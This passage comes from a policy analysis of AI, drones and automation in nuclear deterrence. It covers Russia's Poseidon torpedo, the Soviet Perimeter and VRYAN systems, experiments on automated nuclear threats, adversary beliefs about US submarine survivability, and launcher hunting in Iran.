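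Poseidon could also reach only coastal targets, which would leave inland command centres, missile fields and cities out of range. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect it to improve Russia's deterrent only marginally. By McGeorge Bundy's standard, the destruction of New York by one torpedo would be enough of a catastrophe to deter an attack, but Russia's missiles can already destroy the city. Poseidon is mainly insurance against a future US missile defence that could stop those missiles.

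Poseidon would travel without a person steering it, but it is probably not an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because people would choose its target. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that it could choose one itself. A Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disagreed and expected it to take simple, fairly direct routes because they would be more reliable.

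### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union's answer to the possible loss of its leaders was a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues describe how it would have worked, drawing largely on interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. Someone switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
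3. If they detected one, the system checked its communications with the military General Staff.
4. If no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system passed launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missile silos.

In this version, Perimeter would have automatically bypassed the normal chain of command and given launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. Those officers would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, possibly after the government had been destroyed.

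Accounts differ on how much of an automatic launch system the Soviet Union built. Some former officials said it investigated and possibly developed one but never put it into operation, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Others said Perimeter was active but were unclear about how much of it was automatic. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write without qualification that the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter.

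The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, which seems self-defeating if the aim was to deter an attack. According to former officers, the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader with an ambiguous warning and only minutes to decide might launch for fear of losing the missiles. If retaliation would happen anyway, the leader could wait. Perimeter could therefore have increased the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and its leaders' confidence in that ability, without changing what Washington believed.

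### Are automatic threats more frightening?

A government could also announce an automatic system to frighten an opponent. Threats to start a nuclear war are hard to believe because carrying them out could be suicidal, but an automatic system would launch as programmed even then. The idea comes from Schelling's work on brinkmanship. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other driver to swerve or crash.

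*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. All participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. He threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon if it did. In the human-controlled version, Putin would give the order to launch. In the automatic version, an AI system would launch if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. British and US intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

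The table shows how responses to the automatic threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

| Participants | Believed chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defied the threat | Support for defying the threat | Believed chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | higher | no significant difference | higher |
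| 117 members of Parliament (MPs), 2024 | no significant difference | 9 points lower | no significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read the automatic threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 percent of those who read the human-controlled one. But the automatic version stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment left that sentence out, and the difference in support for defying the threat was no longer statistically significant.

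The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, but their willingness to defy the threat was nine points lower when it was automatic, a difference of about 11 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

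#### What the surveys can say about leaders

Some evidence suggests that leaders respond as the public does. A review of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public found effects in the same direction in more than 98 percent of cases. But other studies have found relatively large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, and these MPs differed from the public on the chances of nuclear use and of an accident.

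MPs know more about politics than most people, but an MP answering a questionnaire is in a very different position from a prime minister in a crisis. The prime minister would have secret intelligence, advisers and allies to consult, perhaps very little time, and responsibility for the result.

The participants could also take the automatic system's existence for granted. A real government would struggle to prove to an enemy that it had such a system, since it would be very unlikely to share the source code. Schwartz and Horowitz note that governments might bluff about having one, hoping to get the benefits without the risks. A government that built a system nobody believed in would give up control without gaining any deterrence.

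The experiments also tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is easier to believe, even without automation. The results are therefore better evidence that an aggressor might be tempted to automate its threats than that an American dead hand would strengthen deterrence.

### What could go wrong

#### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five ICBMs and rated its confidence as "highest". The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He later recalled "a funny feeling in my gut". He correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors.

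An automatic system that launched on warning, like the one in the British experiments, could have started a nuclear war that day. Perimeter, as the former officers described it, would not have reacted, because nothing had exploded on Soviet territory. Waiting for an explosion is much safer, but it means losing many of the missiles in silos. A single accidental or terrorist explosion could still activate a system that waits for one if communications failed at the same time.

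A person in the loop will not necessarily question the machine. In 2003, US Patriot air defence crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that warning systems should show what the sensors actually measured. Petrov's screen, for example, could have reported a "flash" rather than a "missile strike".

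A modern AI system might be better at telling a real attack from a false alarm, but its designers have no data from real nuclear surprise attacks to train it on. It could also work perfectly for years of peacetime without showing how it would perform in a crisis.

#### Hacking and loss of control

In 2011 a US RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. If an uncrewed nuclear bomber crashed in the same way, the United States could lose nuclear weapons as well.

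Hackers might also take control of an uncrewed nuclear weapon, which would have no crew on board to physically disconnect a compromised system. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a third party might use a hijacked weapon to start a war between two other countries, though they consider this less likely.

Cutting the weapon's communication links would close one route for hackers, but they could still tamper with its maintenance software. Without those links, no one could recall the weapon.

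Automatic launch systems would also be a tempting target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues, in which some teams knew of a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system that they could hack. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of these teams launched a nuclear attack.

#### Weapons that arrive too late

A slow weapon could destroy a city after both sides had agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that a Poseidon travelling at 70 knots would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. An ICBM takes about half an hour. Russia could give Poseidon a way to receive a recall order, but radio works badly underwater, and hackers might be able to use the same link.

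In an article cited by Asia Times, Starchak notes that Russia is not obliged to notify the United States of Poseidon tests, which might keep US forces on constant alert.

### What US policy says now

US policy is to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision by the president. China, France and Britain have made similar commitments, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, who do not list Russia among them.

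Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, also agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz described this understanding as informal and called for a legally binding agreement among more nuclear powers. They acknowledged that such an agreement might be impossible to verify.

These commitments cover only the decision, and much of the equipment that carries it out is already automated. From 1968, for example, once an operator had started sending a nuclear order, a US system could finish sending it even if an attack destroyed the command centres.

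All the nuclear bombers in US service have crews. The Air Force's new B-21 is reportedly "optionally manned", meaning it could in principle fly without a crew. In a 2013 report, the Air Force said it might never consider uncrewed aircraft for nuclear strikes. In 2016, General Robin Rand, then head of Global Strike Command, said he planned for the B-21 to have a crew and liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. These statements show a strong preference within the Air Force for crewed nuclear bombers, but they are a decade old and do not bind its current leaders.

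### Why the United States would gain least

The US defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automatic response system of its own. They feared that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones would leave leaders too little time to order retaliation.

This is a serious concern for ICBMs, but submarines at sea don't have to launch within minutes. If the president died in the first minutes of an attack, a successor could order the submarines to retaliate hours or days later.

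The United States can prepare for the president's death without automatic launch. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A computer's order, like a person's, would also need a working link to the submarines.

If an accidental launch would be about as bad as suffering a nuclear attack, automatic launch is worthwhile only if:

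**reduction in the yearly chance of being attacked > yearly chance of launching by mistake**

Suppose the United States has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering a nuclear attack each year, and automatic launch would reduce this chance by only a tenth because adversaries already expect US submarines to retaliate. To lower the overall risk, the system would have to launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years on average. To be 95 percent confident of this, engineers would need to see it run for about 30,000 years without a mistaken launch. A more vulnerable country that could remove 90 percent of the same risk could accept a system nine times as likely to launch by mistake.

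Uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons would be hardest to find underwater, where they would also be hardest to control. US missile submarines already make long patrols, with crews who can repair faults and check that an order is genuine. Uncrewed bombers might be more useful, but bombers would deliver only a small share of the expected retaliation, and the United States could put crewed ones in the air during a crisis.

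If US submarines became easy to find, the United States would depend more on ICBMs and bombers, and arguments for automation like Lowther and McGiffin's would become more persuasive. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike forces instead, which would reduce the temptation to automate without the risk of a computer starting a war.

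## What do adversaries believe, and why might they be wrong?

Nothing in the best-known Chinese and Russian statements suggests that either country's leaders doubt the US ability to retaliate. Their comments on drones, sensors and AI are mostly about threats to their own forces. But the leaders could come to overrate their submarine-hunting technology, and the United States would struggle to convince them otherwise, because the facts that would prove US submarines are safe would also help an enemy find them.

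### How belief parts from capability

Leaders learn about weapons mainly from reports, which can be wrong. In late 1983 NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, a US missile with a range of 1,800 km, which could not reach Moscow from its planned sites in West Germany. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review of US intelligence by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 km. Soviet radars and satellites had only just increased Moscow's warning time for a missile attack to at least 15 minutes. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II cut this to about eight.

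Mistakes like this one make an adversary more afraid of the United States. The opposite mistake, in which an adversary overrates its own weapons, is a greater threat to US second-strike capability.

Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI's effect on deterrence will probably depend as much on what states think it can do as on what it can do. His example is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface vessel that the US Navy tested for hunting submarines. Some observers thought such vessels could make submarines detectable throughout the oceans, while others doubted their sensors and range. Johnson writes that the perception of a new threat to nuclear forces would create distrust whichever observers were right, especially if one side's forces were much weaker. His argument is persuasive about the decision to attack, because leaders have to make it before they know the result. Once an attack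 begins, however, the number of submarines that survive depends on what the uncrewed vessels can really do.

### Hype, distrust and calibration

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three stages in the life of a new technology. At first, hype leads people to think it works better than it does. Disappointments and accidents then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. With enough experience, they reach calibration, when their expectations match its performance.

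Horowitz writes mostly about how states use AI in their own nuclear forces, but he also warns that during the hype stage militaries may overrate AI surveillance and take more risks in a crisis. The table applies his stages to an adversary whose drones hunt eight US missile submarines. The drones' chances of success against each boat are made up, and each boat's fate is assumed to be independent of the others.

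| Stage | Real chance of destroying each boat | Believed chance | Real chance of destroying all eight | Believed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | 10% | 95% | practically zero | 66% |
| Trust gap | 90% | 50% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Calibration | 90% | 90% | 43% | 43% |

**In the hype stage**, an attack that is certain to fail looks likely to succeed. People who work with machines are prone to trusting them too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and two colleagues in which participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A sonar officer might likewise accept a computer's mistaken report of a US submarine.

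Horowitz and colleagues note that false data can fool neural networks into making wrong identifications with high confidence. A good decoy could therefore make an adversary more certain that it had found a submarine. In a war, the adversary would waste weapons on the decoy, but before the war, its false confidence could encourage it to attack.

In the **trust gap**, the drones work but the adversary's leaders don't believe it. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. More recently, soldiers in a survey preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities. Such distrust would protect the United States for a time, because its submarines would still deter an enemy that could in fact destroy many of them. That protection could disappear if one impressive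 exercise convinced the enemy's leaders that the drones work.

Horowitz wants people's beliefs about a system to match how well it works, and that is clearly the right goal for a missile-warning system. Accurate beliefs about submarine-hunting drones, however, help the United States only as long as the drones work badly. If they worked well and an adversary knew it, the United States would have to rely much more on its ICBMs and bombers. Horowitz does allow that some inaccurate beliefs promote stability. His example is slight distrust of an effective algorithm for detecting missile attacks, which could stop operators from relying on it too much.

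#### Would a navy learn the truth?

A navy learns how far to trust its drones' reports by finding out which ones were wrong. This is difficult when the drones are searching for US missile submarines, because the US Navy will not confirm whether a reported submarine was there. In the earlier example of a moving search, the drones reported about 600 false contacts and at most eight real ones. An admiral who wanted the programme to succeed could mistake many of the false contacts for real submarines.

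China's navy could test its drones against its own submarines, whose positions it knows. But Chinese missile submarines are noisier than American ones, so drones that found them easily might still miss a US submarine. The tests could therefore leave China's leaders too optimistic, even if they were run and reported honestly.

Adversaries can learn from a search that finds nothing. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that a new sensor network can find US missile submarines, and that a working network would detect at least one submarine in 80 percent of month-long trials. After one trial with no detections, they should lower their estimate to about 17 percent, and after a second such trial, to about 4 percent. They could learn this without the United States revealing anything, but false contacts could prevent them from noticing that the search had failed.

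Horowitz calls his model notional and says there is not yet enough evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. An early accident can turn a military against a technology for years. People in the same government can also be at different stages of the model. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. A political leader who had seen a demonstration might therefore trust the drones more than the officers who operated them do.

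### Why the United States cannot simply prove its submarines are safe

Stefanick writes that a country that relies on missile submarines must convince its adversaries that the submarines will survive. But he notes that the United States, Russia and China have published few details of how they protect theirs, especially in and near port, where the submarines are visible to satellites.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory announced that its software could hear a US missile submarine 50 km away. To refute this convincingly, the US Navy might have to publish how much noise the submarine makes. Chinese engineers could put that number into the sonar equation and work out how good their sensors would need to be to hear it. The Navy could deny the claim without giving evidence, but Chinese leaders would expect a denial whether the claim was true or false.

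Public research is more useful for reassuring China because Chinese scientists can check Stefanick's and Sanchez's calculations without trusting the US government. The physical limits described in both studies also apply to Chinese sensors as much as to anyone else's. But neither study can prove that no navy has a secret way to find submarines.

A navy that could find US missile submarines would have good reason to keep that secret, because the United States would change its patrols or send escorts if it found out. The Soviet Union learned much of what it knew about US success in tracking Soviet submarines from the Walker-Whitworth spy ring, according to the Advisory Board. Without those spies, Soviet leaders might have kept trusting submarines that the US Navy could follow.

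A navy can also have reasons to advertise that it can threaten enemy submarines. In its Maritime Strategy of 1986, the United States openly said that its attack submarines would threaten Soviet missile submarines throughout a war. Stefanick quotes the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes, who wrote in 2020 that the US Navy had recently "let it be known" that it was considering attacks on Russian missile submarines. Such a threat can force an enemy to keep ships and aircraft at home as guards, even if it is a bluff. Neither a navy's public claims nor its silence is therefore strong evidence of whether it can find submarines.

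### How a computer model can feed fear

Leaders who lack reliable information may turn to a model. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that it could not assess the balance with the United States without the program.

The Advisory Board describes how VRYAN worked. It went into use in 1979 and drew on a database of 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

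| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | desirable margin |
| 60 | safe from a US first strike |
| 45 | VRYAN's result by 1984 |
| 40 | critical threshold |

The Politburo reportedly received VRYAN's results once a month. If the result fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

A score like this depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a country has 90 percent of its rival's military strength but only 30 percent of its economic strength. If the two count equally, the country scores 60, which VRYAN's designers considered safe. If military strength counts for only a sixth of the total, the same country scores 40, the critical threshold.

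VRYAN also measured the wrong thing, because a country with a much smaller economy can deter a stronger one if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. US analysts later ran simulations approximating VRYAN, and the Advisory Board concluded from them that after a surprise US attack, Soviet forces could have delivered about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 their war plans required. That shortfall would have been disastrous for the war plans, but 1,500 warheads were still far more than the Soviet Union needed to destroy the largest American cities.

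The Advisory Board suspects that VRYAN appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and it seemed to turn a confusing question into a number. A modern AI model could have the same appeal. It could process far more data than VRYAN and still reach the wrong answer if its designers misjudged how quiet US submarines are.

The United States may have accidentally added to Soviet fears. The FBI noted that some US double-agent operations had given the Soviets material that could have suggested the United States was planning a preemptive attack.

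#### Did Soviet leaders believe it?

The Advisory Board could not tell how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo, and found no link between the program and Soviet military plans. The declassified text does contain a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if its score fell below 40, but the passage introducing that claim is blacked out.

Historians also disagree about the wider Soviet "war scare" of the early 1980s. The CIA (1997) judged genuine fear a more accurate explanation than disinformation. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, argues from Warsaw Pact archives that the program was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Many accounts hold that Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack, but Miles denies this.

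Miles also quotes a conversation from July 1981 in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the chief of East German intelligence that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". Andropov thought it wanted enough military superiority to win without fighting. He had little reason to misrepresent his views to a close ally, so this is better evidence of what he believed than a public speech.

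The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Soviet leaders could have feared that the United States would be able to disarm them within a few years and still not have expected an attack in any particular month. VRYAN shows that a nuclear power will put great effort into a misleading model of its own vulnerability, but there is no good evidence that the model nearly started a war. The model also made Soviet leaders doubt their own forces, not American ones.

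### Chinese claims about US submarines

The most dramatic Chinese claim also comes from a computer model. Recent Chinese articles describe simulations in which AI helps to detect and track even the quietest submarines, despite decoys and evasive manoeuvres. This would cut the survival of enemy submarines "to 5 percent".

RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, by two researchers at the British defence think tank, gives several reasons for doubt. The simulations assume many layers of active and passive sensors that share their data, and presumably a lot of information about how the target submarines sound. China would have to put a lot of equipment in the area, which would be practical mainly in waters it already controls or in narrow straits. The articles also do not show that China has built and tested the sensors and communications it would need. The paper treats the simulations as support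 for a concept rather than a description of an existing capability.

The claim is about submarines operating against the Chinese navy, and these would mostly be US attack submarines near China. RUSI notes that some of them will carry long-range hypersonic missiles, which could threaten China's nuclear forces if the United States used them alongside its own nuclear forces. China may therefore want the network partly to protect its ability to retaliate.

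Even if the 5 percent figure applied to US missile submarines in the open ocean, it would not guarantee a successful attack. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of eight submarines would still face about a one-in-three chance that at least one survived, as in the first row of the hype table.

China has reasons to publish such claims whether or not its leaders believe them. RUSI presumes that the state approved the articles, and reads them as a warning that China's defences against submarines in nearby waters will eventually be insurmountable. That might discourage the United States from sending submarines to defend Taiwan. The Chinese researchers may also want funding. Stefanick, who relies on Chinese technical papers for data, cautions against treating them as statements of the Chinese navy's priorities or policies.

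Other Chinese writing shows more respect for US capabilities. The Maritime Executive describes an unusually candid Chinese article about US undersea surveillance near China. It calls the United States the "powerful enemy" and describes a system that combines sensors on shore, at sea, underwater, in the air and in space. According to Asia Times, Chinese military theorists also argue that the usual sequence from detection to attack is easy to disrupt, and they want a "kill web" that could find another route if one link failed.

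These articles are better evidence of what Chinese specialists think than the 5 percent claim, because admitting weakness is poor propaganda, though it can help justify a bigger budget. The specialists' caution also matches outside assessments. CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* reports that most scholars consider the Chinese navy far behind Western navies in undersea warfare, though it has started to address its shortcomings.

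### Chinese readings of Operation Spiderweb

Chinese commentators seem to have taken Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers mainly as a warning that nuclear forces in general, including China's, are vulnerable. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific*, an essay by two American students, summarises several of their reactions.

In 2021, analysts writing in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, had already described swarms of drones overwhelming defences to attack mobile missile launchers and their support facilities. Other Chinese academics thought that the remote locations of nuclear forces would limit what drones could do. After Spiderweb, analysts at the state news agency Xinhua wrote that such attacks were becoming technically easier and harder to defend against. A professor at Renmin University in Beijing predicted that other countries without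 nuclear weapons would develop ways to strike nuclear forces.

Some Chinese analysts correctly pointed out that the United States lacks hardened hangars for strategic aircraft. The essay cites a count by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, that China built more than 400 aircraft shelters in a decade while the United States added 22 in the Indo-Pacific. But the essay does not quote anyone in China who concluded that losing bombers would leave the United States unable to retaliate.

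The students recommend using drones to exploit Chinese fears and make China spend more on defence, which gives them a reason to emphasise those fears. Their claim that Spiderweb "effectively eroded Russia's strategic nuclear deterrence" is exaggerated, because Russia keeps most of its deployed warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. China's shelters are stronger evidence of concern than any article because they cost money, but China began building them long before Spiderweb and may have meant them to protect against US missiles.

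### What Russian leaders have said

In 2018 President Putin announced the Poseidon torpedo as an answer to US missile defences, in what is probably the best-known Russian statement about an uncrewed nuclear weapon. The announcement suggests that Russia worries that its own retaliation might not get through, or wants Americans to know that it would. It does not imply that Russia could escape US retaliation.

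Russian officials' complaints after Ukraine attacked their early-warning radars were also about the safety of Russia's forces. The officials suspected US involvement, which suggests they saw the United States as dangerous rather than weak.

Horowitz links Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. This is an inference from Russian behaviour, not something Putin said, but it fits his emphasis on defeating American defences.

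### What US commanders tell their adversaries

Foreign governments also learn about US vulnerabilities from American officials. In the Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (24 August 2026), an unnamed official at US Strategic Command said the command's leaders had discussed the attack among themselves and that it was "something we still even talk about today".

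A second official said the command was working with policymakers so that defenders could do what was needed to protect strategic assets, according to DroneXL. This implies that defenders could not yet do everything they thought necessary. The official's remark and the Northern Command general's admission that the continent's air defence command was not ready for a domestic drone swarm could together convince an adversary that US bases are easy targets.

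The adversary would also have reason to discount the remarks. The Examiner's reporter was travelling with Defense Secretary Hegseth, who was touring defence manufacturers during a Pentagon push for more drones. Officials who want money or legal powers have an incentive to stress the danger. But the remarks also conflict with Strategic Command's main job, which is to convince adversaries that its forces would survive.

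Officials cannot easily warn Congress that US bases are vulnerable without Beijing and Moscow hearing it too. Public warnings may make adversaries think less of US defences for the years it takes to improve them, but if officials stay silent, the bases may remain vulnerable. The remarks about Spiderweb probably did little harm to deterrence, because they concerned bases and command infrastructure, and neither official is quoted as doubting that US submarines could retaliate.

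### Does any adversary doubt US retaliation?

None of these statements shows a Chinese or Russian leader doubting that the United States could retaliate. The 5 percent claim comes closest, but it concerns waters near China and a network that China has not been shown to have.

Dismissing such claims as propaganda would still be a mistake. In 1984 US intelligence agencies said they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The agencies treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. The Advisory Board later found that the evidence did not justify so much certainty. It recommended that analysts set out each major explanation and estimate its probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it.

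The table applies this method to the 5 percent claim, with made-up numbers. It adapts the three explanations that the Advisory Board considered for Soviet behaviour.

| Explanation | Probability | Harm if the US wrongly rejects it | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda aimed at the United States | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Researchers or officers seeking money or influence | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
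| Leaders really believe they could find US missile submarines | 5% | 100 | 5 |

The least likely explanation deserves the most attention, because a leader who held that belief might risk a nuclear attack. US analysts should keep looking for signs of that belief even if they think the articles are probably propaganda.

Private orders and expensive preparations would be better signs of what adversaries believe than public statements. Soviet missile submarines on duty needed four hours to launch before 1980, but only 20 minutes by the mid-1980s. Secret speeches by KGB officials also matched the public warnings about a US attack. The Advisory Board relied on this kind of evidence to conclude that the fear was real, though Miles's archival findings show that such evidence can still mislead.

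If China's leaders expected to escape US retaliation, they would probably be preparing to track US submarines across the open ocean and to intercept missiles launched from any they missed. But China's sensors are concentrated near its coast, and it has no publicly known nationwide missile defence. This suggests that its leaders still expect the United States to be able to retaliate. The evidence is limited, however, because leaders who had concluded otherwise would have good reason not to say so.

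## How would fear of losing retaliation change what each side does?

A nuclear state that fears losing its ability to retaliate is likely to build more missiles, hide them earlier in a crisis and prepare to launch them on warning. In the worst case, it may strike first. US drones and sensors give China, Russia and North Korea more reason for this fear than their systems give the United States. Americans may therefore be in more danger from a frightened adversary's reactions than from a disarming strike. The agreements governments have discussed could prevent some accidents, but most would not make any country's forces harder to destroy.

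### Who has more to fear?

Drones threaten mobile launchers far more than they threaten submarines in the open ocean, because cameras, radar and radio work much better over land than underwater. Russia, China and North Korea rely on mobile launchers, which the United States does not have.

Chinese military researchers worry that US AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies described in Stanciuc (2026), *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. These researchers don't speak for China's leaders, but CSIS's estimate that few Chinese launchers would survive a US first strike suggests that the worry is reasonable.

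This fear can end up harming the United States. Aiming two warheads at each of the 450 US silos would take 900, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has only about 600. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, despite slower production in 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2025). That would be enough to aim two at every US silo, if enough of the warheads were on missiles that could reach them. China might have built those warheads only to be sure of retaliating, but US planners would still have to treat them as a threat to the silos.

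### How drones could track mobile launchers

The area an attacker has to search for a mobile launcher grows with the square of the time since it last saw the launcher:

**area to search = π × (launcher's speed × time since last sighting)²**

For a launcher moving at 40 km/h, this gives:

| Time since last sighting | Distance the launcher could have moved | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 km | 35 km² |
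| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,300 km² |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,000 km² |

The real areas are smaller, because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads. But if a satellite passes over every two hours, there is still a lot of ground to search. A drone that stays overhead can keep the launcher in sight, and if it is armed, it can attack within minutes. Horowitz adds that algorithms could combine data from many sensors fast enough to follow launchers almost in real time.

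The US MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone that can stay airborne for more than 27 hours, can already do much of this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* describes US military videos from the 2026 war, many apparently filmed by Reapers, in which US weapons hit launchers, some of which were moving.

Keeping the drones from being shot down is probably a bigger obstacle to doing this on a larger scale than money. If it takes three Reapers to keep one in the air over each launcher, following 100 launchers would take 300 Reapers, which would cost about $5 billion at about $16 million each. But Iran shot down about ten Reapers in the first two weeks of the war, and the US Air Force has considered retiring the Reaper because it is too slow and visible to survive against defences like China's. Making the drones autonomous would not hide them from enemy radar.

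#### Why finding one is not destroying all

A disarming strike would require having every launcher in sight at the same time. If drones keep each of 20 launchers in sight 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be in sight together only about 12 percent of the time. With 100 launchers, that falls to about 0.003 percent.

The attacker must then send each location to a weapon, which has to arrive before the launcher moves. Horowitz argues that an attacker would probably hesitate because so much could go wrong, especially against an enemy that was actively hiding its launchers. His argument is strongest for a large force that has already dispersed. A surprise attack on launchers still in their garrisons would avoid most of these difficulties.

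### Israel's campaign against Iranian launchers

Israel's hunt for Iranian missile launchers in June 2025 is the most successful on record, if Israel's figures are right. The Israeli military said on 16 June that it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total (IDF 2025). It also said it had hit more than 20 missiles minutes before Iran could fire them.

Drones played a large part in the campaign. They attacked about 500 targets in Iran, according to the Israeli news site CTech, which quotes a security source as saying that their noise alone deterred launch crews. The London think tank IISS (2026) counts the operation among the region's notable successes for drones. CTech names the Heron TP and Hermes 900, which normally have remote crews, so the campaign is better evidence about drones in general than about autonomous weapons.

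CSIS reports that Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles and later ones only tens. Israel claims to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000. Launchers were a good target because Iran had far more missiles than vehicles to fire them. In an essay for the US Marine Corps University, Atashjameh argues that the number of launchers matters as much as the number of missiles. This is especially true of a conventional force, which has to keep firing to do serious damage, whereas a nuclear launcher may need to fire only once.

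#### What happened in 2026

The longer US and Israeli campaign of 2026 was less encouraging for launcher hunters. The estimates of how many Iranian launchers remained differ greatly:

| Source of estimate | Date | Share of launchers remaining | Launchers trapped underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military officials | early April | 20–25% | not counted |
| US intelligence | early April | about 50% | may be counted |
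| US official | early May | about 75% | Iran had reopened almost all its underground stores |

The April figures come from Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Their sources said launchers had survived mainly because Iran hid them in tunnels and caves, and that Iran had also succeeded in moving launchers after firing them. The May figure comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). By then, a ceasefire had given Iran a month to dig launchers out, which may explain part of the rise.

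Israel estimated Iran's force at about 470 launchers before the war. On that basis, the two April estimates differ by around 120 to 140 launchers, even after five weeks of intense surveillance by two of the world's most capable air forces. US planners seem to have overestimated the damage they could do to missile sites, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. President Trump said in May that Iran had "probably 18, 19 percent" of its missiles left, when the US official's figure was about 70 percent. He may have been boasting, but a leader who really made such a mistake about an enemy's nuclear missiles could start a war expecting almost no retaliation.

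The number of missiles Iran had left was still uncertain in November, when US officials gave a range of 1,500 to 2,500. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said such estimates could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

#### Why a nuclear case would differ

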